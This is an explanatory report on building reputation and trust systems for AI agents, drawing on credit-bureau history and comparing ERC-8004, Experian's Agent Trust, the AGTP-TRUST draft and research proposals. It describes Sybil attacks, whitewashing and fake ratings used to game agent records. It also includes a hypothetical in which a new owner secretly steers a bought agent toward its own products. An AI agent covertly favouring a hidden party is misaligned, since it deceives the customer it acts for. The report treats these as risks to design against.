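# Designing reputation systems for AI agents with the lessons of credit reporting

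## What does a credit bureau do, and why is something like it proposed for AI agents?

A credit bureau collects records of how people or firms pay their debts and sells reports on them. Lenders buy the reports because they cannot see how a stranger has treated other lenders. Three bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, dominate the US business, and landlords, insurers and employers also use their reports. Since 2025, a similar need has arisen with AI agents, AI systems that act on someone's behalf, including making deals and payments, without approval of each step. Agents now buy goods, data and computing time, and some hire other agents, often ones they have never dealt with. Companies and standards groups have responded with shared records of agents' identities and past conduct, and with scores based on those records. Some of these projects openly copy credit bureaus. Chainlink's *Qova*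 presents a hackathon project whose makers call it a "credit bureau for AI agents", and Experian itself launched an agent registry in April 2026.

### One late payment, from lender to lender

Suppose a borrower lets a credit card bill run more than thirty days past due. The bank that issued the card is a furnisher, meaning a lender, debt collector or other body that supplies records to a credit bureau. Once a month the bank sends the bureaus a file on its card accounts, and this month's file lists the borrower's account as late instead of current. Most furnishers use one format, Metro 2, which the bureaus' trade association developed in 1997. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that supervises the large bureaus, describes the contents of such a file in *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012). The file starts with a record identifying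 the bank, then has an entry for each borrower with name, address, Social Security number, date of birth, credit limit, account status and up to 24 months of payment history, and ends with a record of the totals.

The bureau runs quality checks and then works out whose credit file each entry belongs in, a step called matching. It has no outside register to settle the question, relatives share names and addresses, and people write their own names in different ways. If the match is right, the bureau adds the late payment to a file that already holds the borrower's other accounts ("trade lines"), debts in collection, bankruptcies, and a list of those who have asked to see the file. The file does not include income or savings.

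Some months later the borrower applies to another company for a car loan. That company is the relying party, meaning the one that consults a record or score to decide whether to deal with someone. It orders a credit report and usually a score, which is a number that a statistical model produces from the report. It pays one fee for the report and another for the score, and it chooses the model, most often one from the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO). The common models rank applicants by the chance that they will fall 90 days behind on a new loan within two years. Scores run from 300 to 850, and in FICO's published illustration, one bank card payment 30 days late takes 90 to 110 points off the score of a borrower with a cleaner record and a score of 780, but only 60 to 80 points off a score of 680.

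The car lender may now refuse the loan or charge a higher rate, and the decision is the lender's alone. If it does lend, it will probably report the new account, since most furnishers also buy reports.

No law requires lenders to report to credit bureaus. In 2012, about 10,000 furnishers sent the three bureaus monthly updates on 1.3 billion accounts, and the ten largest supplied more than half of the data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives two reasons why lenders report. A lender that withholds its data risks its peers doing the same, and borrowers pay more promptly when they know their payments are being reported. Lenders also have reasons to withhold data, because the bureaus sell lists of reliable payers to their competitors. *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus, Credit Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (Cooper, 2023), written for the US Congress, notes that some large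 card companies leave out the amounts their customers pay, possibly for this kind of reason. Borrowers generally cannot choose whether their data is reported.

### Lending to strangers

Before credit bureaus existed, local merchants gave small amounts of credit to people they knew, but a New York wholesaler selling to shops several states away had no such knowledge. In 1841 Lewis Tappan, a textile merchant who had failed in the financial panic of 1837, founded the Mercantile Agency to supply it. Bunk's *Rate the Room*, a book excerpt on the early history of credit rating, describes how confidential correspondents around the country sent what they knew of local firms to a New York office, which turned their letters into reports for sale. By August of that year Tappan had 133 subscribers. An early advertisement invited doubters to bring a list of their bad debts and look up how each debtor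 had stood on the agency's books on the day of the sale. Checking whether the people who lost money would have found a warning is still a good test of any reputation record. The agency later became R.G. Dun & Company, the forerunner of Dun & Bradstreet, and Harvard Library's *R.G. Dun & Company Credit Reports* describes it as the first successful commercial reporting agency.

Tappan's reports covered firms. Organisations that tracked ordinary consumers appeared in New York around 1870 and had spread across the country by 1890, according to an article in Financial History (2017). Cities were filling with strangers, and shopkeepers who judged them by appearance were often misled, because well-dressed customers were often the worst payers and shabby ones without references could be entirely reliable. Some of the new organisations kept little more than blacklists, while others published yearly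 books that rated more than 20,000 people. The Retail Credit Company, founded in 1899, is now Equifax. In the early 1970s the United States still had over 2,250 bureaus, most of them local. Computer databases and national card issuers then made local coverage much less useful, and many small firms sold their records to large ones. Bureaus began selling scores only in the late 1980s.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 followed a scandal in which investigators collected neighbours' gossip about drinking and unmarried couples, and some invented damaging information, according to *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)* by EPIC, a US privacy organisation. As amended, the Act requires a bureau to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" (U.S. Code, *Compliance procedures*). This does not require every report to be correct; Maneesha Mithal, a Federal Trade Commission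 official, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that bureaus cannot guarantee full accuracy. If a consumer disputes an entry, the bureau must investigate free of charge and correct or remove whatever it cannot verify, usually within 30 days. It may release reports only for purposes listed in the Act, such as credit, insurance, employment and renting, and only to users who identify themselves and certify their purpose. A company that turns someone down because of a report must tell them so and name the bureau, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *A Summary of Your Rights Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2015). Most bad marks lapse after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten. Amendments in 1996 extended the law's duties to furnishers, the businesses that supply information to bureaus.

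### One agent hires another

Suppose a small importer uses an agent to handle supplier contracts. When a contract arrives in Korean, the agent finds a translation agent in a registry, a shared store of agents' identities or records. The translation agent charges a few dollars, which the importer's agent pays through x402, a protocol launched in May 2025 that lets software pay for online services in digital currency. The translation comes back within a minute, and no person on either side has looked at the deal. Nobody at the importer reads Korean, so a bad translation may go unnoticed until a shipment goes wrong.

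This is the wholesaler's problem with the roles reversed, since the buyer is now the one who risks being let down. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) starts from the same problem. When buyers cannot fully judge quality beforehand, a good history brings a seller future customers, and the fear of losing them gives the seller a reason to do honest work. Credit reporting relies on a similar fear to encourage borrowers to pay on time.

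Before paying, the importer would want to know which agent this is and who runs it (identity), what its operator authorised it to do (authority), how it has behaved on earlier jobs (conduct), and who pays if the translation is wrong (recourse). The operator is the person or company that runs an agent and must answer for it. A good answer to any one of these questions does not answer the others.

A digital signature can prove that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but it does little to establish identity if the holder is untraceable. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk for Nordic merchants, Birch (2026) calls an agent's credential "a well-signed statement about nobody" when the chain of authority behind the agent starts with a shell company.

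Authority concerns the limits that a person or company has set. It matters to the translation agent too, because the importer may not have allowed its agent to spend the money. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, proposes that a service check the operator's signature, then whether the customer's permission covers this exact action and is still in force, then the service's own spending caps and other limits. The customer gets a receipt they can challenge. These checks don't depend on the agent's past, and they may be enough for many routine requests.

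An agent's reputation is based on its conduct. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on agents that pass work to other agents, lists what a record of finished jobs might hold: success or failure, computing power and time used, whether the agent met its deadlines and constraints, and how the customer judged the result. A score would be a number or grade computed from that record. The paper also describes using it to decide how much freedom an agent gets. Agents with little trust would face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of each transaction, while those with a strong record would work almost freely.

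Such a record doesn't oblige anyone to refund the importer. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising agents' payments, points out that a buyer that turns a score straight into a payment decision may put any sum at risk, because the score sets no limit on the amount. theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau*, an analyst's essay, goes further and says that nobody yet provides recourse when an agent fails. The writer's company sells products to fill that gap, and the essay mentions an exception, a company that in February 2026 took out insurance covering its AI agents' actions. Escrow, which holds the payment until someone has approved the work, is also a partial answer. It would return the importer's few dollars but do nothing about the shipment.

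Some writers leave conduct off the list. Birch has merchants ask which agent this is, whom it acts for and whether that person gave the instruction. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, names identity, limits on authority, and accountability with the power to revoke. Both are writing mainly about shopping, where the merchant mostly needs to know that the payment will stand. Most of the reported activity is also in shopping. Birch cites 10 million US downloads in 40 days for Muse, an agent from Meta whose purchases average over $200. Track record matters a good deal more to the importer's agent, because it is the buyer and is paying for work that it has not seen.

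Credit bureaus have only ever dealt with conduct. Lenders check identity separately, borrowers sign for their own loans, and contracts, collateral and courts settle who pays. Credit scores can be so narrow because these other arrangements already exist. For AI agents, the systems for tracking conduct, checking identity, assigning responsibility and settling who pays are all being built at the same time.

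### Matching the parties

Most of the roles in credit reporting have a counterpart in agent markets, though the fit varies.

| Credit reporting | Agent market | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower | Agent, with an operator behind it | The operator bears any debts, but the record may name only the agent |
| Furnisher | Rater: whoever submits feedback about an agent | Bureaus vet furnishers; an open registry may take feedback from anyone |
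| Credit bureau | Registry, and whoever computes scores from it | The registry may be a company's database or a public blockchain |
| Credit report | Record of past jobs | A late payment is an entry in a ledger; the quality of a job is often an opinion |
| Credit score | Agent score | Credit scores predict a defined event, such as a 90-day delay; "good work" has no such definition |
| Next lender | Next customer (the relying party) | The customer may itself be an agent, deciding in seconds |

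The furnisher's row matters most for what a record is worth. A bank reports what its own books show, under a legal duty to be accurate, and it has usually lent money to the person concerned. Someone rating an agent may have bought one translation from it, or none. In that respect an agent's record looks more like the seller ratings on an online marketplace than like a credit file. The length of the record matters too. Gatta and colleagues separate the level of a reputation from its maturity, the amount of evidence behind it, because the same score means less after three jobs than after three thousand. In credit reporting, a record too short to support a reliable score is called a thin file, and every new agent starts with one.

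theCUBE Research complains that the new agent registries already resemble credit bureaus too closely. It describes them as private companies holding files on subjects who cannot inspect the scoring model or appeal the result, and points out that the law took decades to restrain the same arrangement for people. The essay has a point about timing, but it treats rather different registries as if they were the same. The rights in the 1970 Act belong to individuals, so agents do not have them.

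Four other differences are more fundamental. First, an operator can copy an agent, so that a thousand running instances share one good record, or create many identities that vouch for one another. Using false identities to sway a system that counts each as a separate party is called a Sybil attack. Second, an operator can change an agent's instructions or underlying model overnight while its name and record stay the same. Third, bureaus update their files monthly, which suits loans that run for years, but an agent might complete thousands of jobs between two updates. Fourth, an agent is not a legal person. Birch writes that "Agents do not have money, rights or liabilities", adding "Yet", so some person or company must stand behind each one. When nobody can trace that operator, a bad record does the operator little harm, because they can drop the identity and start again under a new one, a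 practice called whitewashing. A borrower can't escape a bad record this way, because the name, date of birth and Social Security number in the file still belong to the same person. Some designs for agents therefore require a stake, which is money that an agent or rater deposits and loses if found to have misbehaved.

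## How do the reputation systems now offered for agents work?

The importer's agent needs evidence of good work, while an online shop that takes an order from a shopping agent needs to know that a real customer has agreed to pay. ERC-8004, a public record of feedback on the Ethereum blockchain, mostly serves buyers like the importer, and Experian's Agent Trust serves the shop. An internet draft called AGTP-TRUST would give each agent one score for both purposes, and researchers have proposed more detailed records of the work itself.

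### ERC-8004: a public record of feedback

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single company can alter or delete an entry. In *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed using one to record agents' identities and conduct. De Rossi works at MetaMask, which makes software for holding digital currency, Crapis at the Ethereum Foundation and Ellis at Google. They pointed out that the common protocol agents could already use to exchange messages and tasks assumed the two sides trusted each other. The design has changed a good deal since the first draft in August 2025. Its identity and reputation registries have run on Ethereum's main network since 29 January 2026, and on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, since early February. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 registered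 agents and over 150,000 feedback entries by 13 May.

The translation agent's owner starts by registering it. The identity registry issues the next free number as a token, which the owner holds in a wallet, an account controlled by a private key. The token links to a registration file stored elsewhere, which gives the agent's name, the web addresses of its services and any identities the owner claims for it on other blockchains. The registry doesn't check these claims or require owners to identify themselves. The registry also stores a payment address, which the owner can change only by proving control of the new one. Owners can sell their tokens. A sale clears the payment address, so the buyer has to set it again, but the feedback stays attached to the agent's number.

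After the job, the importer's agent sends an entry to the reputation registry. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), documentation from a blockchain infrastructure company, describes these fields:

| Field | What it holds | Possible entry for the translation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent number | The agent that the rater is rating | 4117 |
| Value | A whole number, which may be negative | 87 |
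| Decimals | How many digits of the value come after the decimal point | 0 |
| First tag | What the value measures | "starred", a quality rating out of 100 |
| Second tag | An optional further label | "korean" |
| Endpoint | The address of the service used (optional) | The agent's translation service |
| File link and hash | A link to a longer report, and a fingerprint that reveals later changes (both optional) | The job details and a payment receipt |
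| Rater's address | The wallet that sent the entry, which the registry fills in itself | The importer's wallet |
| Index | A running count of this rater's entries about this agent | 1 |

The value can measure almost anything. In the examples in SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, 9977 with two decimals means that a service was available 99.77% of the time, while 560 appears once as a response time in milliseconds and once as revenue in dollars. Only the tag distinguishes the two uses of 560, so an average that ignored the tags would be meaningless.

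The registry stores the value, the tags and a mark for withdrawn entries, and other programs on the blockchain can read them. The endpoint, link and hash go into a log that only software outside the blockchain can read. The linked file has to name the agent, the rater, the time and the value. A task description and proof of payment, such as the x402 transaction, are optional, so a rater need not show that they bought anything. Even an honest rater may not know how good the work was. The importer's agent can measure how quickly the translation arrived, but if nobody checks the translation against the Korean, a quality rating of 87 is partly a guess.

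Any wallet can submit feedback on an agent except the owner's and those the owner has approved to manage it. An older draft on Ethereum's standards site required the agent to sign a permission before a customer could rate it, with a warning that fake raters could still get through. The live version doesn't require this permission, so an agent can't stop a dissatisfied customer from rating it, but strangers can rate it too. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis of Ethereum data up to 9 June 2026, found that most feedback comes from ordinary wallets and that agents rarely rate one another.

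If the shipment goes wrong a month later because of a mistranslated clause, the importer can revoke its 87 and post a lower number. Only the wallet that sent an entry can revoke it, and the registry marks the entry as revoked without deleting it. Anyone may attach a response to an entry. The translation agent could show that it gave a refund, or a monitoring service could label the entry as spam. A response doesn't change the entry's value, and nobody rules on who is right. If a rater posts something false and refuses to withdraw it, the agent's owner can only reply, whereas a US credit bureau would have to investigate such an entry.

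### Who turns the feedback into a score?

The reputation registry can return the number of entries and their average, but whoever asks must first list the raters to include. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, the documentation for one adaptation of the programs, explains that this requirement is meant to reduce spam and Sybil attacks. The designers left further scoring to others, expecting competing services to use the same public data to score agents, rate the raters and perhaps sell insurance.

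Quicknode runs one such service, a website for browsing agents. It ignores revoked entries and keeps only values between 0 and 100 that carry an approved tag. It then averages the values for each tag separately, counts distinct raters as well as entries, and gives less weight to wallets with little history. It also marks an agent down if raters have revoked many entries about it. This last rule seems to be a mistake, because an agent can lose points when a rater corrects an error. Quicknode's own list of reasons for revoking includes ratings sent to the wrong agent and bugs that the agent has since fixed.

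A relying party can also ignore the scores and pick raters it trusts. SATI's guide suggests that infrastructure companies could test agents regularly, perhaps once a week, and post whether each one responded and how fast. Such a company would resemble a furnisher much more than a one-time customer does, because it would report its own measurements of many agents over a long period. It could tell the importer that the translation agent is online, but not whether its Korean is good.

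The validation registry, the third part of the design, is meant to supply stronger evidence. The agent's owner asks a validator to check a job and links to the inputs and outputs. The validator posts a result, which is a number from 0 to 100 in ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation*. The validator might rerun the job with a stake at risk, verify a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the output, or use secure hardware to confirm which program ran. The last two methods would show that the agent ran the model it advertised, but that model could still translate badly. Because the owner chooses the validator, a relying party would also need to know something about the validator.

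Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry on the main networks as of 13 May 2026, and Chain.Love describes that part of the standard as still under revision. The live system therefore depends on feedback. Xiong and colleagues concluded that this feedback cannot yet serve as a trust signal, partly because it is cheap to fake.

### Agent Trust: a credit bureau vouches for the shopper

Experian announced Agent Trust on 30 April 2026. In Experian's example, a consumer asks an agent to find a noise-cancelling headset for a trip. Experian first verifies the consumer and the payment method, according to its product page *Trust is the foundation of agentic commerce*. It then links the consumer, their device and the agent, a step it calls Human-to-Agent Binding, so that a shop can trace each purchase to a verified person.

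The agent compares headsets and prepares an order, and the consumer approves it. Experian checks the order against what the consumer authorised, including the amount and the merchant, and issues an Agent Trust Token. The token combines identity, consent and fraud risk into a single signal for the shop. Payment can go through Visa, whose system replaces the card number with a substitute.

The Agent Registry follows an agent from one purchase to the next, while a token relates to a single purchase. Experian's (2026) announcement describes "dynamic trust scoring" based on behaviour and other risk signals. Peters (2026), the company's chief innovation officer, writes in *Experian Agent Trust* that the registry evaluates behaviour continuously. Businesses can use the scores to approve agents with a good history, and to challenge or block those they cannot verify.

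Network companies do some of the checking. Cloudflare, which handles about 20% of internet traffic according to Experian, and its competitor Akamai run servers that sit between visitors and websites. In Digital Journal's *Q&A*, Peters says that both will use these servers to separate agents tied to a verified person from other bots in real time. Websites need this because bots now make 57.5% of requests for web pages, according to a June 2026 Cloudflare figure cited on Experian's product page. Checking agents this way gives the score a different kind of power from a credit score, because a lender reads a report and makes its own decision, whereas a rejected agent might never reach the shop's own software.

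Experian's service for agents is mostly an extension of its fraud business rather than a credit file. The announcement describes identity checks and fraud prevention, but no payment reports from lenders and no information about the quality of an agent's work. The service suits the headset shop, but the importer would learn very little from it, since a translation agent can belong to a verified person, act within its authority and still translate badly.

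Experian has also published much less about its scoring than the ERC-8004 projects have about theirs. Neither the announcement nor the product page lists the behaviours that count, names the businesses that report them, or explains how an operator could contest a low score. Experian does promise on its product page an auditable record for disputes and chargebacks, but these concern individual purchases. Peters argues that fixed software rules cannot secure agents built on generative AI, because such agents decide as they go and are hard to predict. Their unpredictability is a good reason to keep monitoring them, but it also means that a score based on last month's behaviour may be a poor guide to this month's.

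### AGTP-TRUST: a standard score from any issuer

The Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP) is a proposed protocol for traffic between agents. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) is its companion draft on trust, written by Chris Hood of the company Nomotic. Hood submitted it as an individual through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Such Internet-Drafts expire after six months. He calls it an early working draft, in which the list of score components and the way to compute them are still placeholders. The June 2026 version added a comparison with credit bureaus, and its 30 October replacement kept the comparison.

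Hood gives each agent a tier for its identity and an independent score for its behaviour. To reach Tier 1, an agent must pass a cryptographic check when it registers. The registrant can prove control of a web domain, enter the registration in a log that outsiders can inspect, or prove control of both a domain and a blockchain address. Tier 2 agents only claim to belong to an organisation and carry a warning, and Tier 3 is for testing. Agents need Tier 1 to make payments or take part in chains of delegation. A Tier 1 agent with a poor history might score 0.30, and a Tier 2 agent with a good one 0.85.

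Scores run from 0 to 1. Zero marks an agent as untrustworthy, and Hood recommends almost never awarding a 1. New agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60. In credit reporting, a borrower with a thin file may have no score, so the lender knows that evidence is missing. Under the draft, a score of 0.50 could belong to an agent with no history or to one with a mixed history. The starting range also encourages whitewashing, because an operator whose agent has fallen to 0.30 could register a new one and be back near 0.50, unless relying parties also consider how long an agent has been in service.

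Each score carries the time when its issuer computed it, and Hood suggests how old a score may be for different uses:

| What the agent wants to do | Maximum age of the score |
|---|---|
| Look something up | 24 hours |
| Run a task with no outside effects | 1 hour |
| Change something outside, such as a record | 5 minutes |
| Pass on a task with elevated authority | 1 minute |
| Make a purchase or other payment | 30 seconds |

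These limits are far stricter than the monthly updates of credit bureaus, but they do not quite fit the draft's other advice. Hood asks issuers to refresh the scores of agents that make purchases at least every five minutes. A score refreshed exactly that often would be too old for a purchase 90% of the time. The time stamp also shows only when the issuer calculated the score. An issuer could recompute a score from month-old evidence ten seconds before a purchase, and it would still meet the limit.

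An issuer may break the score into dimensions. Hood names five: how well the agent's identity was established, technical proof of what software it runs, its history of behaviour, its reputation with other agents, and its compliance with policy. In the draft's example, an agent scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.85 on four of these and has no value for reputation with other agents. Its overall score is 0.78, below the plain average of 0.825, so the issuer has given more weight to the weaker results. Hood recommends this approach so that a strong history cannot make up for a doubtful identity. The history score is based mostly on rule-breaking, such as exceeding a budget or acting outside permitted limits, along with time in service, so an agent could do very well on it and still produce mediocre work.

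The issuer signs the score, and a relying party has to check the signature, the time and whether it recognises the issuer before using the score. Hood compares the issuer's formula to FICO's and calls it the provider's intellectual property, but also recommends that issuers publish their method and weights.

The draft invites Experian, Equifax, TransUnion and newcomers to become issuers. They would run the signed logs from AGTP agents through their own models and publish scores in the common format, without having to adopt AGTP themselves. Hood argues that the bureaus' experience with large data flows, regulation and disputes transfers to agents. The draft sets out no dispute procedure, so an operator who disagrees with a score would depend on whatever the issuer offers. A bureau that scored agents would already have staff and software for handling disputes, but it might have no legal duty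 to use them, because the rights in the Fair Credit Reporting Act belong to individuals.

### Research designs: judging the work itself

Researchers have paid more attention to whether the job was done well. A paper on delegation lists what a record of finished jobs might include and distinguishes reputation from trust. It defines reputation as an agent's public history, and trust as a threshold that each customer sets privately for a particular job. An agent with an excellent reputation might still fall short of the threshold for a risky contract. Systems that publish a single number make it easy to confuse reputation with trust.

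The paper compares three kinds of evidence about an agent. The first is a tamper-proof ledger of its results, which an agent could exploit by accepting only easy jobs. The second is signed statements from other parties about specific skills, such as translating legal documents. The third is an assessment of how the agent worked, including how clearly it explained its reasoning and whether it followed safety rules.

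It also considers subcontracting. If the translation agent passes half the contract to another agent, it would monitor that agent and send the importer a signed report on its performance. The importer would then be relying on the translation agent's ability to supervise. If an agent's score dropped suddenly, the system would immediately cancel its access permissions along the whole chain of delegation. This would limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but a single false report could also shut down an honest one.

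Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a more detailed record for agents that do software work. Each finished task would produce an entry with seven parts:

- the agent
- the task
- the verification regime, meaning what someone checked and how
- the outcome
- the strength of the check
- the time
- an integrity field for later disputes, reversals and penalties

An automated scan of the code counts as a weak check, running tests as a stronger one, and a review by an expert who tries to break the code as stronger still.

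The framework sorts these entries onto separate cards for each type of work. Chishti and colleagues illustrate this with two agents competing to audit the security of a financial program that handles $10 million. The first has completed 500 debugging tasks with a success rate of 92%, which automated tests confirmed. The second has done only 50 debugging tasks, at 88%, but also 30 security audits, at 85%, all of which experts reviewed. If a system combined all tasks into one success rate, the second agent would have about 87% and the first would win. But the first agent's security card lists only ten tasks, which automated scanners checked, so the framework favours the second.

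A policy engine uses the cards to decide which agent gets a job, how much access it has and how closely to check its work. It could reject the first agent for the audit, or accept it only with a larger stake. An agent that performs badly can lose its stake and face stricter checks on later jobs. Newcomers could earn a record through smaller or more closely supervised tasks.

Separate cards split one long record into several short ones, so an agent that has done 500 jobs of ten different kinds might have ten thin files. Short records leave an agent's true success rate uncertain. An 85% success rate over thirty audits is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 68% to 94%. The framework also ranks checks by strength but has no measure of how much stronger one is than another, which it needs to weight the entries. Chishti and colleagues list this among the open problems, along with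 how to treat new agents. Their proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it on a working market.

Even so, their entry has a field for the type of check, which the ERC-8004 entry lacks. In ERC-8004 a rater may link to a report on how they judged the work, but the number looks the same whether an expert spent a day on it or a script produced it in a second. Requiring such a field would let a relying party tell the difference without opening every report, though somebody would still have to confirm that the check took place.

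### Schemes that only verify identity

Some companies that deal with agents use narrower systems that verify agents without scoring their past conduct. Under Web Bot Auth, a bot's operator publishes a public key and signs each web request with the matching private key, so that a website can check who sent it. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, as Experian describes it, lets merchants verify an agent through Visa's network and helps confirm that it may act for a particular consumer.

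This avoids many of the difficulties of a reputation system. There are no raters to bribe and no formula to dispute, and an honest new agent can pass the checks on its first day. For the headset shop that may be nearly enough, as it was for Loosemore's public services. But the checks won't show the importer which of two properly identified translation agents regularly gets delivery dates wrong.

The reputation systems depend on such checks, because a record is of little use if nobody can tell which agent it describes. Experian designed Agent Trust to work alongside Visa's protocol, and Hood records identity in the tiers and conduct in the score. An owner can leave blank the part of the ERC-8004 registration file that lists ways to establish trust, in which case the registry serves only as a directory.

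### The four designs compared

| | ERC-8004 | Agent Trust | AGTP-TRUST | Research designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes on record | Numbers with tags, sometimes with a longer report | The link between person, device and agent, plus the agent's behaviour and fraud signals | Signed logs of actions, rule violations and proof of identity | The result of each job; in AgentReputation, also the type and strength of the check |
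| Who supplies it | Any wallet except those of the agent's owner and approved managers | Experian, from sources it has not listed | Agents' own systems, other agents and the issuer | Customers, or verifiers who check the work |
| Who scores it | Anyone | Experian | Any issuer, with its own formula | The marketplace's reputation service; each customer sets a threshold |
| Who reads it | Anyone, including other programs on the blockchain | Shops and payment companies, with enforcement by network companies | Agents and gateways that recognise the issuer | Customers and marketplaces choosing an agent |
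| How someone can answer a record | The rater can revoke it and anyone can respond, but nobody decides | No published way to contest a score | Left to the issuer | AgentReputation logs disputes and reversals, but does not settle who decides them |
| Status in late 2026 | Running since January, without the validation registry | On offer to businesses since April | One author's early draft | Proposals on paper |

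## What should a record be attached to when an agent can be copied, changed or sold?

The importer's agent can look up the translation agent by its number, 4117, and find dozens of ratings. Those ratings help only if the system that earned them will also do the next job. Credit bureaus face a related problem. Whenever a furnisher sends a file, they must decide whose record each entry belongs to, and they sometimes choose wrongly.

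### How bureaus match a debt to a person

The Federal Trade Commission gave an example in a 2004 report to Congress. A furnisher reports a new account for a K. Smith, aged 26, of 111 First St., without a Social Security number. The bureau's closest file belongs to Kevin Adam Smith, who has the same age and address. He is probably the borrower, but it could also be Kendra, his new wife, whose own file is still under her old name. If the bureau adds Kendra's account to Kevin's file, it creates a mixed file, which contains information about more than one person. If it opens a new file and the borrower is Kevin, he has a fragmented file, with his history split in two. (Some borrowers fragment their files on purpose to escape a bad history.) Stricter matching means fewer mixed files but more fragmented ones. Furnishers were sending nearly two billion updates a month, so even a rare error could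 affect many people.

A reliable number for each person would settle most of these cases, but the bureaus told the Commission that 5 to 10% of requests for reports came without a valid Social Security number, and that furnishers left it out even more often. Typing errors in Social Security numbers are also hard to catch, because they can easily produce somebody else's number. In a credit card number, the last digit depends on the others, so an error nearly always makes the number invalid. The bureaus therefore accepted Social Security numbers with seven or eight of the nine digits right if the name and address matched well enough. This helped them link records despite typing errors, but it could also mix up relatives. TransUnion once sent out Jerry Crabill's report together with that of his brother, whose first name began with the same letter and whose Social Security number differed by one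 digit.

### Matching on names alone: TransUnion v. Ramirez

In 2002 TransUnion began selling lenders an extra check of applicants against a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, with whom American businesses may not deal. A vendor's software compared only first and last names. TransUnion matched no other information by name alone, according to the appeals court's opinion attached to its petition to the Supreme Court (TransUnion, 2020). For tax liens and bankruptcies, it used at least one other identifier, such as an address or date of birth.

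In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went with his wife to a Nissan dealership in California to buy a car. His credit report carried an alert that his name matched one on the Treasury list, and the salesman refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car in her own name. The report had enough information to clear him. It gave his middle initial as L and his birth year as 1976, while the two listed men were Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s.

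TransUnion had already lost a similar case. Sandra Cortez, another car buyer with a false alert, sued in 2005, and in 2010 a federal appeals court pointed out that the bureau could have compared birth dates. TransUnion responded by changing "match" to "potential match" and requiring names to be identical, not just similar, which cut the false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. If those figures are shares of everyone screened, the software was still wrongly flagging about one applicant in 200. TransUnion presented no data showing that any of its alerts had ever been correct.

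Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 others who had asked for their own reports in the first seven months of 2011 and received a similar letter about the list. More people probably had false alerts, since most consumers don't request their reports. A jury awarded the group more than $60 million, which the appeals court cut to about $40 million. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that only 1,853 of them could claim damages for the inaccurate files. TransUnion had sent those people's reports to potential creditors, and the majority held that this had harmed their reputations. It had kept the alerts on the other 6,332 in its internal files during those months, which the majority held had caused them no concrete harm. The parties later settled for $9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *TransUnion Reaches $9 Million Deal in Terrorist Watch List Suit* (2022).

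The majority's distinction between stored and published errors would mean little in a public registry such as ERC-8004, where anyone can read an entry as soon as a rater posts it. Agents do have one advantage over borrowers, because a blockchain gives each agent a unique number and a rating cannot be attached to the wrong agent just because two names look alike. But the system behind a number can change while the number stays the same, and the record then becomes a mixed file that combines ratings of the old system and the new one.

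### What can change behind a constant number

| What changes | Example | Trace in ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The translation agent moves to a cheaper model | None |
| Instructions | A new line tells it to skip annexes | None |
| Tools | It loses its legal dictionary | None, unless the owner had listed the tool as a service |
| Operator | The owner leases the agent to another firm | None, if the token stays in the same wallet |
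| Owner | The owner sells the token | A public transfer |

The registration file doesn't help much in identifying the agent. In the draft on Ethereum's standards site, the file may include version numbers, but those in the example belong to the communication protocols, not to the agent. The owner can also edit the file, and if it is at an ordinary web address, the edit leaves no trace on the blockchain. One commenter on the Ethereum Magicians forum argued that the standard registers service endpoints and never defines the agents behind them. This seems right, because the record is attached to a number that its owner can point at anything.

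The owner can also sell the number. De Rossi and colleagues' first draft identified an agent by its web domain and wallet address and mentioned transferable tokens only as a possible future direction, but the registry now in use is built on such tokens. Ethereum's draft *ERC-8217* would tie a registration to another token so that the two change hands together. A developer may have an honest reason to sell an agent, such as retirement, and a buyer who changes nothing may deserve some credit for the agent's history.

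Customers may not notice when an agent is sold. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) imagines a company that uses an agent to choose suppliers. One supplier buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it towards the supplier's own products. A check of the software alone might find nothing wrong, so the customer would need to learn about the new owner. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which contributed to the Agent Name Service, a standard for checking who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version and whether either has changed.

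### Four possible units, three hard cases

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that an agent's identity should bind together its operator, service address, model or software version, spending authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. The list is sensible, but it leaves open what should happen to the record of past behaviour when one of the other items changes. That depends on what the record is attached to. It could be attached to the underlying model, which thousands of unrelated agents may share; to a version, here meaning one exact combination of model, instructions and tools; to an instance, meaning a single running copy with its own memory; or to the operator.

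| Unit | Overnight model update | A thousand copies | Sale to a new owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent swaps its record for that of every agent on the new model | They share a record with strangers' agents | No effect, whatever the buyer does to the instructions |
| Version | The record starts again from nothing | They share one record, as long as they stay identical | The record follows the software |
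| Running instance | The record usually ends, because the agent restarts | A thousand thin files | The record lasts until the buyer restarts the agent |
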